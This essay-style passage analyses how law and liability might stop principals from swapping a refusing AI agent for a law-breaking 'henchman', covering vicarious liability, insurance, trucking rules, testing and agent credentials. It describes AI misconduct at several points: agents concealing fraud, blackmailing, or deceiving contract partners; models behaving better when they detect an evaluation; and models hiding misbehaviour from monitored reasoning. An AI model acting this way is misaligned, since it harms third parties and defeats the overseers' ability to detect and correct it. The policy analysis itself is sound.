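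Other philosophers object to judging the scientist only by results. Glover discusses the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Bernard Williams defended a related idea about integrity with the example of a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. If the traveler shoots one captive, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was far from obvious that the traveler should accept. Glover replies that a traveler who refuses in order to keep clean hands leaves other people to suffer the consequences. Glover also thinks we confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing with their decision.

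This reply is much weaker in the first chauffeur's case. If the traveler refused, 19 people would die. But if the employer is certain to find an equally careful driver who will do 70, the chauffeur's refusal harms only the chauffeur, who loses a job. Even someone who finds Solzhenitsyn's principle self-indulgent has little reason to object to it here. A worse replacement would change this. If the chauffeur could have driven safely at 70 and the replacement will also drive drunk, refusing may put pedestrians in more danger. That risk is a good reason for agents to be lenient about minor offenses, but a poor reason to help with serious ones, since any agent could excuse almost anything by imagining a worse replacement.

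People disagree about whether an AI system can have moral reasons, but the developer who decides what it refuses certainly can. The developer is in a stronger position than Glover's scientist, because one decision can change what millions of copies do. If the developer supplies a fifth of the agents on the market, making all of them refuse raises coverage by up to 20 percentage points.

### How much harm refusals prevent

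An agent can be right to refuse even if its refusal prevents little harm. The first chauffeur can be right to refuse even if someone else drives the same route at 70 the next month. But a legislator deciding whether to require such refusals also has to consider what the replacement will do.

Suppose 1,000 employers want their chauffeurs to speed, and the yearly value of speeding to them is spread evenly between $0 and $3,000. As before, the expected fine is $12 a year. If every chauffeur were willing, about 996 employers would have their chauffeurs speed. If 80% of chauffeurs refuse and each candidate costs $150 to try, finding a willing one costs $750 on average, so about 746 employers still find speeding worthwhile and the refusals stop about 250. If the chauffeurs are software and cost $1 each to try, finding a willing one costs $5 on average, and the refusals stop only about two employers.

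In the software case, warnings could matter more than the difficulty of finding another agent. If 100 of the employers didn't know the speed limit and would obey it once they did, a clear explanation from the first agent would stop those 100, however easily they could find another. So a developer whose customers can easily leave might prevent more harm by having its agent explain its refusals than by having it refuse slightly more often.

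The number of refusals is a very poor measure of the harm prevented. At 95% coverage, a principal who keeps searching receives an average of 19 refusals before finding a willing agent. A developer or regulator who counted each refusal as a prevented offense would record 19 successes, even though the principal went on to commit the offense.

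## Making the principal liable

If Shah's employer has to pay the fine for speeding no matter who is driving, replacing a chauffeur who refuses to speed doesn't reduce the fine. In the earlier model, e, the expected sanction on the principal, is then the same for every agent. The employer may still gain by switching, because e may be smaller than what the violation is worth. But the employer has no advantage over someone who speeds in their own car, and the police can deter both by catching them more often or fining them more.

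### Ordering an offense and employing the offender

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1984) defines a principal's liability as vicarious when the principal pays for a wrong that it did not order, authorize or encourage. An employer who tells the chauffeur to do 70 in a 60 zone is directly liable for giving the order. An employer who never mentions speed and keeps whichever chauffeur gets to the office soonest has not ordered speeding, but is vicariously liable if that chauffeur speeds and injures a cyclist.

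Few people object to direct liability. Laski (1916), in *The Basis of Vicarious Liability*, thought that anyone could understand why a master who gives orders should answer for the consequences. Criminal law generally holds such a person liable too. Under a US federal statute, a person who willfully causes someone else to do what would be a federal crime is punishable as if they had done it themselves. The intermediary doesn't have to be guilty of anything, so a principal who orders an AI agent to commit fraud can't escape liability by pointing out that software has no legal duties.

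British law goes further with employers of drivers. If an employer issues a timetable that a driver can meet only by speeding, a court can treat the timetable as evidence that the employer procured the offense. For example, a court could do this if the timetable allowed 26 minutes for a 30-mile trip on a road with a 60 mph limit, since the driver would have to average 69 mph.

A principal can also be directly liable for choosing a bad agent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an employer may be negligent if it hires someone with known dangerous tendencies who could foreseeably injure others on the job. They suggest that courts or legislatures could treat using an AI henchman as negligence in itself, making the user liable for damages for any resulting injury.

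Sykes explicitly leaves out principals who knowingly hire a dishonest or inept agent, because they have done something wrong themselves. A principal who replaces a law-abiding agent in order to get a violation is at fault in the same way, and so is easier to hold liable in legal theory than an ordinary employer whose driver was careless. But it is difficult to prove why the principal switched. Vicarious liability doesn't require proof of the employer's motive, because the injured person has to show only that the driver was at fault and was working for the employer at the time.

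### Who can afford to pay

Economists have long argued that it may not matter whether the law makes the principal or the agent liable. Suppose driving at 70 for a year adds a 1-in-500 chance of a crash that does $2 million of damage, so the expected damage is $4,000 a year. If only the chauffeur is liable, a chauffeur who understands the risk will want about $4,000 more in pay. If only the employer is liable, the employer bears the $4,000 directly. Either way, speeding costs the employer about $4,000 a year, more than the $2,857 of time it saves.

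Sykes gives two conditions for this result. The agent must be able to pay any judgment in full, and the two parties must be able to divide the liability by contract at little cost. The second condition often fails because negotiating over unlikely accidents is rarely worth the trouble. Employers usually have a legal right to recover damages from a careless employee, but Sykes cites evidence that they very rarely use it. The second condition is also harder to meet for crimes than for accidents, since a court is unlikely to enforce an agreement about who pays for a crime that both parties planned.

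The first condition fails whenever the agent is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes and so isn't deterred by them. Sykes shows that if only the agent is liable, the principal and agent together gain the part of the judgment the agent can't pay, multiplied by the probability of the judgment. If the chauffeur has $50,000, the gain is 1/500 of $1,950,000, or $3,900 a year. The chauffeur risks losing only $50,000, so he will accept the risk for about $100 a year.

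| Who is liable for the crash | Expected yearly cost to employer and agent | Expected yearly loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chauffeur, who has $2 million | $4,000 | $0 |
| Only the chauffeur, who has $50,000 | $100 | $3,900 |
| Only an AI driver, which has nothing | $0 | $4,000 |
| The employer, who has $2 million, whoever drives | $4,000 | $0 |
| The employer, who has $500,000, with an AI driver | $1,000 | $3,000 |

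If a poor chauffeur is the only person liable for speeding, it is well worth it for the employer to have him speed. This is no longer true once the employer is also liable and can pay. An AI agent is the extreme case because it has no assets and no fear of punishment, so making it liable without its principal would achieve nothing.

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this gap in a 1986 article on the judgment-proof problem. People who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful, avoid dangerous activities or buy insurance. Sykes adds that when a business doesn't pay for the damage its agents do, its prices don't reflect that damage, so it charges too little and grows too large. A delivery company that didn't have to pay for injuries caused by its robots would undercut competitors that paid for their drivers' accidents.

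Victims often have no good alternative to suing the principal. Rasmusen (2004) observes that victims usually can't recover the loss from the agent, who may be too poor, may have fled, or may have protected their assets from the courts.

Liability also changes how the principal uses the power to fire. Sykes points out that a principal who can cheaply observe what an agent does can give an instruction and discharge an agent who disobeys. In Shah's example, without liability, the employer has reason to fire the careful chauffeur. If crashes cost the employer $4,000 a year, it has reason to fire the fast one instead, and it could identify that driver with any cheap device that records the car's speed.

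How well a liable principal could supervise an AI agent is less clear. Software can keep a complete record of its actions, which human employees don't. But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A principal may have a log of ten million actions but no practical way to tell which were unlawful.

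The last row of the table shows that principals can be judgment-proof too. An employer with $500,000 risks only $1,000 a year and would go back to speeding. At these odds, an employer must have about $1.4 million at stake before liability outweighs the time saved. The problem is worse for bigger harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills a million people. Any reasonable award of damages would bankrupt the company that built it and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to avoid making such a disaster even worse. The article proposes punitive damages as a remedy. Courts would have to award them for smaller accidents that revealed the larger risk, because a company already bankrupted by a disaster couldn't pay them.

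### Firms that hand over their dangerous work

An employer who is liable for what employees do may try to have somebody else employ them. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999) describes how in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but could not collect the fine, because the company was worth $32.

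Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behavior across the American economy. They studied hazards such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, which may cause illness decades later. This delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying, and large claims give it a strong reason to try. For example, it can leave the dangerous stage of production to a small firm that may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

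Ringleb and Wiggins analyzed how many small firms entered different American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts greatly expanded liability. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that companies' shedding of dangerous work may be a significant problem.

The number of new firms is indirect evidence, however. In *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, Hamilton (1998) showed that greater liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay its damages in full. In Hamilton's model, part of a firm's expected damages grows with its output. If liability rises mainly for that part, firms do better to shrink, which can leave room for new ones. In one of Hamilton's examples, quadrupling that part of the damage halves each firm's best level of output. This kind of entry would be harmless,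 because firms in the model still spend the right amount on safety. Hamilton did not show that this happened after 1967, only that Ringleb and Wiggins's result doesn't rule it out.

Alberini and Austin used more direct evidence, from reports of chemical spills between 1987 and 1995. During those years the number of states that made polluters pay for cleanup regardless of fault rose from 27 to 40. After allowing for the fact that states with worse spills are more likely to pass such laws, they found that the laws made spills less serious. Without that adjustment, the laws can look useless or even harmful. They also found signs that companies were leaving riskier processes to smaller firms, which have less to lose. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that small firms may have specialized in riskier work without necessarily becoming more numerous. If so, counting new firms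 is a poor way to measure the problem, but the finding still suggests that liability shifts some of the danger to firms that can't pay for the damage.

So liability reduced harm overall even though some companies seem to have avoided it, which is encouraging for Shah's view. But vicarious liability usually covers employees and not independent contractors. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that this loophole encourages organizations to hire contractors with too few assets to pay damages, and discourages them from controlling how agents work even when control would make the work safer. Shah's employer could stop employing chauffeurs and book rides from a company whose only asset is one leased car.

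With AI agents, this would be even easier. Life Sciences needed a chemical plant, workers and two people willing to run it. A company that sells the services of an AI henchman might need only a rented server and a bank account, and its owners could close it after the first lawsuit. The customer would say it had bought a result from an independent business and did not control the methods. A customer who ordered the offense would still be directly liable. To reach customers who avoided asking about the methods, a legislature would have to make them liable for the acts of some contractors as well, or require contractors to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they might do.

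### How trucking law treats the people who set the schedule

Lawmakers have already faced a version of Shah's problem in trucking. A customer wants a delivery by six, a dispatcher promises it, and a driver who refuses to speed or skip rest loses the job to one who will. If police fine only the driver, the customer and dispatcher who set the deadline pay nothing.

Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies in every state and territory except Western Australia and the Northern Territory, imposes a set of duties called the chain of responsibility. These cover employers, schedulers, loaders, and the businesses that send and receive the goods, among others. Since October 2018, each of these parties has had to ensure the safety of its part of the work so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes making sure that its conduct doesn't cause or encourage a driver to exceed the speed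 limit. Executives have a separate duty to check that their companies comply. When these duties took effect, the maximum penalty for recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury was A$3 million for a company, and A$300,000 and five years in prison for an individual.

Another provision, which applies even more directly to switching, bars anyone from asking a driver to do something that the person asking knows, or ought to know, would make the driver speed. The request is an offense even if the driver refuses. In the earlier model, a principal facing 80% coverage has to ask five candidates on average to find one who agrees. Under this rule, the principal commits an offense with each request, and the four candidates who refuse are potential witnesses. Higher coverage therefore means more offenses as well as a longer search.

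In November 2015 the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, prohibited trucking companies, their customers and freight brokers from coercing drivers to break federal safety rules. Coercion includes threatening to withhold work from a driver who has objected that a trip would require a violation, or withholding it to punish the objection. The maximum penalty was originally $16,000 per offense. Drivers have 90 days to complain. An older federal rule forbids trucking companies to schedule runs that drivers could complete on time only by speeding. A separate statute lets drivers fired for refusing to break safety rules win back their jobs and lost pay.

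These rules make the firing itself unlawful, whereas ordinary liability arises only after the replacement does something wrong. If the rules applied to ordinary cars, they would raise k, the fixed cost of switching, for Shah's employer. But an employer who hires a fast driver from the start hasn't coerced anyone, and a driver who wants to keep working in a small industry might not complain.

There is little good evidence on how much either approach has reduced speeding. Australia's 2018 duties took effect at the same time in all the participating states, so researchers have few places to compare. The number of coercion complaints wouldn't be enough to tell either, since a low number could mean that coercion is rare or that drivers are afraid to complain.

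Australia's approach would transfer to AI agents more easily than the American one. A ban on asking for an unlawful act applies no matter who receives the request. Someone still has to find out about the request, though, and a software agent would keep a log of it only if its developer or owner arranged that. The American coercion rule depends on a driver who has a livelihood to protect and a reason to complain, whereas an AI agent that loses a task has lost nothing a court could restore. A law could forbid principals to give a task to another agent after one has refused it as unlawful, but that would punish people whose first agent was wrong. It would make more sense to require the principal to get a reasoned second opinion and keep a record of it.

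### Shah and O'Keefe on enforcement

Shah thought that holding owners liable would be enough once researchers had solved alignment. Societies already use enforcement to control lawbreaking, so Shah expected it to provide most of the benefits of law-following AI without anyone building the law into machines. Shah compared the choice to raising a law-abiding teenager, and felt much better about explaining the laws and supplying incentives to follow them than about trying to rewire the teenager's brain.

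An AI that is aligned with its owner will try to keep the owner out of trouble, so holding the owner accountable deters the AI without any need to punish it. Shah also expected police with their own AI systems to be better than today's police at investigating what an agent did and inferring why. Society could make these investigations easier by giving AI agents fewer rights than people and building them to be more transparent.

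The owner's liability does seem to influence the agent's behavior. But an agent that cares about its owner's interests responds to the penalty the owner can expect, so liability will deter it less if the owner is unlikely to be caught or unable to pay. For the $500,000 employer in the table above, speeding costs $1,000 a year and saves $2,857, so an AI aligned with that employer would drive at 70.

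The argument about police is less certain. The police may have very capable AI systems, but so may the suspect. Giving agents fewer rights wouldn't make them easy to search, because an AI assistant's records contain its owner's letters, finances and medical history. Searching the agent is in practice searching the owner, who does have rights. Shah acknowledged that the argument also depends on alignment working for the police's own AI systems. If nobody can align AI systems with their owners, the police can't rely on theirs to help catch criminals.

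Another participant in the thread asked about AI agents that could use nuclear or other weapons to prevent anyone from holding them or their owners accountable. Shah conceded that if enforcement were impossible and the owners were hostile to the rest of humanity, building the law into the agents would be more likely to work than incentives. Shah put the chances of success at 5% and about zero, respectively, and said the numbers were made up. But Shah would bet against both assumptions and didn't think such cases were a good reason to focus on law-following design.

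Cullen O'Keefe replied in the thread that liability gives an agent a reason to conceal what it has done to protect its principal. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 4* develops this into a fuller case against relying on vicarious liability. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

Concealment is the most serious of them. Suppose a fraud is worth $100,000 to a company, the penalty is $1 million, and investigators normally catch one such fraud in five. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the company should expect to lose money on the fraud. If a skilled agent can hide the evidence so well that investigators catch only one in 50, the expected penalty falls to $20,000. The penalty would have to rise to $10 million to restore the old deterrent, and the company may be unable to pay that much, so concealment makes the judgment-proof problem worse. It also makes a henchman more valuable,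 since an agent willing to commit the fraud will probably be willing to hide it too.

How much this matters depends on the offense. A roadside camera can catch a speeding car, but an agent that falsifies accounts also controls many of the records that would expose it. Lawmakers could respond by requiring principals to keep their agents' logs where the agents can't alter them, and by penalizing principals whose logs are missing. This would help only if the penalty were large enough that a guilty principal would rather hand over the log than withhold it.

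O'Keefe's point that the doctrine is unsettled is weaker. In 2022, O'Keefe could cite many legal scholars who disagreed about whether vicarious liability or product liability applies to harm from AI agents. That's a good reason not to rely on the courts as they stand, but a legislature could settle the question in one section of a statute. O'Keefe's objection that an AI lacks personal liability is also only partly convincing, because larger penalties on owners could partly make up for that if the owners can pay.

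The argument O'Keefe considers most decisive is that an aligned agent can avoid creating liability for its principal only if it can work out whether its actions would break the law. If it can do that, O'Keefe argues, having it obey the law directly would be simpler and strictly better. A henchman that hides a fraud reduces its principal's expected liability, but hiding the fraud doesn't make it legal, so an agent that cares only about whether the act is legal has no reason to conceal it.

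This is a good answer to someone who thinks law-following agents are too difficult to build, because an agent that can respond to its owner's liability already has most of the legal knowledge it needs to obey the law directly. But it doesn't answer the chauffeur objection. Even if developers could make every agent obey the law directly, some principals may still not choose such an agent. The second chauffeur also knows the speed limit. O'Keefe compares the two designs from the point of view of society, which can prefer the better one, whereas Shah's employer is choosing as someone who wants to get to work.

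Liability and law-following design are more useful together than they appear in this dispute. A principal who must pay for an agent's offenses has a reason to buy an agent that doesn't commit them, especially offenses the principal never wanted. If enough customers think this way, suppliers will gain business by building law-abiding agents, whereas the emissions garages in New York gained it by being lenient. This would raise coverage without a legal mandate. The incentive won't work on the kind of principal Shah had in mind, who wants a particular violation and expects to get away with it.

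### What insurance does to the incentive

Many principals who become liable will buy insurance, and the insurer will then pay most of the damages. Liability still affects the choice of agent if the premium depends on which agent the principal uses. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, think the premium mostly won't depend on this, because of what happened with cybersecurity.

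In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff the discounts never really came. Insurers rely on long questionnaires, from which they may learn that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so badly. Most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

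Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI. Companies rarely publicize the harm their AI systems do, the systems change too fast for old claims to predict new ones, and few insurers employ people who can assess the systems. Competition also discourages insurers from inspecting thoroughly, because a customer who finds the inspection a nuisance can switch to another insurer. This is the same as Shah's problem, except that the customer is replacing an insurer.

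Suppose a company's insurance premium is $4,000 whether it uses a law-following agent or a less constrained one that is ten times as likely to cause a lawsuit. Switching to the less constrained agent then doesn't raise its insurance bill, even though the law makes it fully liable. The insurer pays for the extra lawsuits and recovers the money from all its customers, including the careful ones.

Insurers could also help companies avoid liability without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers often bring in lawyers soon after an attack, partly to keep information about it out of later lawsuits. Those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so the insurers can't learn from their own claims.

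Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent enough to analyze and hard to hide. Insurance should therefore work fairly well in the chauffeur's case. Some car insurers already adjust premiums using devices that record how people drive, and Shah's employer would pay more for a fast chauffeur. Insurance policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so a company that orders its agent to defraud someone can't count on its insurer to pay. The criticism applies more to principals who carelessly choose a risky agent than to those who switch agents to commit a serious crime.

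Others read the history of cyber insurance more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, a standard precaution in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but note that a company can adopt it and forget to turn it on for some old accounts. A reply to them published by the Institute for Law & AI describes many new companies competing to help insurers price the risks of AI. Its author works for one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but leaves open whether insurers will reduce harm or merely shield their customers from liability.

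Lawfare's proceedings record the same division among legal scholars. Some participants thought rules adapted from employers' liability could give private companies adequate incentives, but others doubted it because of insurance. If insurers learn to distinguish between agents, perhaps using public tests such as LARA, a less constrained agent could become expensive to insure. A principal would then have a reason to avoid it even if no one ever caught it breaking the law.

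### Current law on harm from AI agents

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred a principal who switches to an AI agent and is sued for the harm it allegedly caused from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, and covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group.

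Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before. The injured person still has to prove a case, usually that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. A company that switched to an agent with a published record of breaking the law would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, while one whose previously reliable agent suddenly blackmailed a debtor would have a better argument.

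The section also applies only when someone sues over a harm. If Shah's employer replaced the chauffeur with an AI that drove at 70 and never hit anyone, no one would have a harm to sue over. Fines and criminal law have to deal with offenses whose victims are hard to identify, such as tax evasion.

The European Union has concentrated on manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

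The directive makes the supplier liable, so it has little direct effect on a principal who switches. It could make suppliers less willing to offer agents that hurt people, if courts decide that such agents are defective. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a supplier whose agent helps with fraud faces little risk of liability under it. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. A principal who removes an open-weight model's refusals could be liable as its manufacturer if the change counts as a substantial modification and the principal then puts the model into service.

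The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue both users and developers of AI systems, but later withdrew it. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal. Claims against principals in Europe therefore still depend mostly on national law.

Contracts also shift liability toward the principal. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that developers disclaim liability in the terms of almost all software. American courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still allow them for software. These terms generally can't stop an injured stranger from suing the developer, but they can stop a customer who has paid damages from recovering the money from the developer. This gives the customer more reason to choose a law-abiding agent and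 the developer less reason to build one.

Neither California's section nor the EU directive penalizes a principal just for choosing an agent that will break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making anyone who knowingly uses an AI agent that isn't law-following liable. Such a rule could reach a principal who switched agents and hid the offense, because investigators would only have to find the agent. They would also have to agree on what counts as law-following. In Aithos's test, even the most compliant agent obeyed EU law in only about 70% of runs, so a strict version of the rule would have applied to principals using any of the tested agents.

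## Restricting the supply of less constrained agents

Shah agreed that constraining the actor is the better method, provided that it covers every actor. Liability is not designed to meet that condition, since it leaves less constrained agents on the market and makes principals pay for what those agents do. A government could instead make such agents hard to build, sell, keep or run. In the earlier model, this would raise coverage, c, or the cost of trying each candidate, t, until searching for a less constrained agent is no longer worthwhile.

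As of late 2026, no American or European law requires private AI agents in general to refuse unlawful orders. Some laws make the largest developers test their models or disclose how they manage risks, but most of the measures below are still proposals.

### Four places to put the duty

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, and they give a sample rule for each group.

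| Who has the duty | Sample rule | How officials could check | Effect on switching | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Take reasonable care that the agent is law-following | Inspect tests and records before release | Raises c | Find a developer the law doesn't reach |
| Possessors | Do not knowingly keep an agent that isn't law-following | Search computers | Raises e | Rent an agent instead of keeping a copy |
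| Deployers, who make an agent available to others | Strict liability if the agent isn't law-following | Buy access and test the agent | Raises c and t | Run a downloaded agent privately |
| Users | Liability for knowingly using an agent that isn't law-following | Examine logs after a complaint | Raises e | Hire a contractor and ask no questions |

They think rules that apply in advance suit developers better than private users, because developers are far fewer and can more easily absorb the cost. But a few developers outside the law's reach could undo much of the benefit. In the earlier example of 50 independent suppliers, each with a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one is willing is 92%. If a law makes 45 of the agents always refuse but doesn't reach the other five, the chance falls to 23%. However, some suppliers may have settled beyond the law's reach in order to sell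 less constrained agents. If those five agents each have only a 50% chance of refusing, the chance rises to 97%, higher than without the law.

A developer who has taken reasonable care has complied with the first rule even if the agent still breaks the law, so a principal could find a lawbreaking agent that was supplied legally. Strict liability closes that gap, because a deployer would be liable however careful it had been.

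Possessing an agent could mean holding its weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run the model. Police could then charge a principal without proving that the agent had done anything unlawful. Suppose the fine is $50,000 and police catch one holder in 15 each year. This adds about $3,333 to e, which is more than the $2,845 a year that Shah's employer expected to gain from speeding. But the company that expected to gain $900,000 from fraud would still expect to gain $850,000 even if police were certain to find the agent, and using the same agent for a second fraud wouldn't increase the fine.

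A possession rule is also the most intrusive of the four, because the police can't enforce it without looking at what people keep on their computers. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that if AI agents become as powerful as they expect, strictly limiting who may possess them could create new risks. Whoever was still allowed to keep such agents would have a large advantage over everyone else.

### Testing before release

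A law could require developers to have each agent tested for legal compliance before release, and forbid deploying any agent that scores below a minimum. O'Keefe and colleagues support this most strongly for agents in government roles. The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but it sets no minimum score for legal compliance.

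A pass mark would be hard to choose. In Aithos's tests, a mark of 90% would have kept every agent off the market, while 60% would have admitted agents that broke the law in up to four runs out of ten. A principal needs only a few attempts to get such an agent to break the law.

Even a strict test can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent agrees to a certain fraud once in every 200 requests. A tester who makes the request 300 times has a 22% chance of never seeing the agent agree. A principal who pays $1 per request will spend an average of $200 to get the agent to agree.

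Lawfare's proceedings list other ways a test can mislead. The questions may not resemble real use, or they may leak into the next model's training data. Developers may also find ways to raise the score without improving the agent. In legal tests, the right answer also depends on the jurisdiction, so an agent that passes a test on Texas law may still fail one on German law.

Agents may also behave better during tests. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), an article about agents that would obey international agreements, cites research in which AI systems changed their behavior when they recognized an evaluation. Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal misbehavior either. The article describes experiments in which researchers penalized models for reasoning openly about misbehavior, and the models learned to leave those thoughts out of their written reasoning.

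Greater legal skill doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that can recognize more unlawful requests may be no more willing to refuse them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got at most a B in law school exams in 2022, according to Lawfare's proceedings, but by 2025 the company's o3 was getting some A+ grades. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a sufficiently skilled legal reasoner could defend an unlawful act so well that human reviewers would not notice the flaw in the argument.

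People can't read a judge's mind, but they trust judges partly because judges decide similar cases consistently and resist improper influence. Testers could likewise put an agent through many hard cases until they were satisfied with its conclusions, without knowing exactly how it reached them. This seems reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it is much less reassuring for one that can tell when it is being tested.

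Testing also costs money, which is hardest on small developers. If approval costs $5 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue will spend 0.05% of it on each approval, but one with $10 million will spend half. Some small developers would give up. That would help to satisfy Shah's condition, because fewer suppliers would have to refuse, but it would also give the remaining companies more power. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, likewise notes that measures to decentralize the AI industry may make enforcement harder.

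Courts could gain too much power as well. If every agent obeys the latest interpretation of a law, one district judge's ruling could change the behavior of millions of agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of any one judge's unusual views, though a mistaken panel could still mislead every agent.

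They generally answer worries about cost and error by proposing a "minimally viable" policy that prevents some of the worst outcomes without paralyzing experiments, and that courts and legislatures can fix later. A regulator following this advice might test only whether agents will help with a few grave crimes. This would do nothing about chauffeurs who drive at 70, but Shah's objection matters much more for grave crimes. Developers also seem to have had more success in preventing agents from helping with such crimes, judging by how rarely Gray Swan's testers could trick the best models into helping with chemical weapons.

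### Disclosing which laws an agent follows

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a lighter duty of disclosure. Developers would have to state which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, and report the results of any tests of how reliably the agents follow them. A regulator could check the disclosure against the agent's actual instructions.

Publishing which laws an agent follows helps a principal who wants to obey the law find a suitable agent. It also helps a principal who wants to break the law, because the list suggests which laws the agent may not follow. At 95% coverage, a principal who can look up the results may need to try only one agent instead of 20. The law could reduce this problem by having developers give the details to a regulator and publish only whether the agent passed, but customers and insurers would then learn less too.

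Disclosure has gone further toward becoming law than the other measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that both acts refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This wording lets legislators describe such conduct without treating the AI system as a person.

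These acts still do little about switching. Neither requires an agent to refuse anything, and California's covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The agent's blackmail of a café over $4,000 would fall far below that threshold. The passage about crimes also concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't apply when a principal orders and supervises the crime.

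### Voiding what an AI henchman arranged

Another approach is to take away what the principal gained. Under American law, a person can already void a contract if they agreed to it because they justifiably relied on the other party's fraudulent or material misrepresentation. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that people could also void disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman induced them to sign. Courts could set aside regulatory orders that come from AI henchmen, as they already do with arbitrary decisions by government agencies.

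In the model, this lowers b, the value of the violation. Suppose a food supplier's agent deceives a restaurant into a five-year contract that overcharges it by $20,000 a year. The supplier expects to gain $100,000. If there is a 40% chance that the restaurant will discover the deception and void the contract before paying anything, the expected gain falls to $60,000. The remedy works even if the supplier is judgment-proof, because the restaurant can stop paying, although money it has already paid is harder to recover.

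The restaurant has to check what kind of agent it is dealing with, and it may never learn the answer. A careful principal would have the henchman plan the deception and a person or a law-following agent send the contract. Voiding contracts also doesn't address offenses such as speeding or theft, which involve no contract.

People might use the rule to escape fair bargains. A restaurant that signed a reasonable contract just before food prices fell would have an incentive to investigate its supplier's software for a way out. Limiting the rule to disadvantageous contracts wouldn't help much, since most contracts look disadvantageous by the time people regret them. A court could require some evidence that the agent's willingness to break the law affected the deal, though this would bring the rule closer to existing law on misrepresentation.

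### Refusing to deal with unidentified agents

Businesses and governments could also refuse to deal with agents that can't prove they are law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the government's own AI agents could do this by checking "agent IDs", which would show that an agent had met a minimum standard on tests of obedience to the law. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes such IDs in a shared system that agents might need when dealing with one another, along with identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company.

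In a hypothetical example of how a check might work, a bakery wants to buy a $12,000 oven from a dealer whose own AI agent handles sales.

1. A testing body gives the bakery's agent a series of unlawful requests, and the agent refuses enough of them to pass. The body issues a credential, a digital file that names the model and version, the test, the country whose law it used, and an expiry date. The body signs the file with a secret key so that anyone can detect a forgery.
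2. A business registry adds a signed statement that the agent acts for the bakery.
3. The bakery's agent asks to buy the oven and sends both documents.
4. The dealer's agent checks the signatures, the expiry date and a public list of canceled credentials. It then sends a random number, which the computer running the bakery's agent has to sign with a secret key linked to the credential. Someone who had merely copied the file couldn't do this.
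5. The computer also reports which model and version it is running. These match the credential, so the dealer's agent accepts the order.

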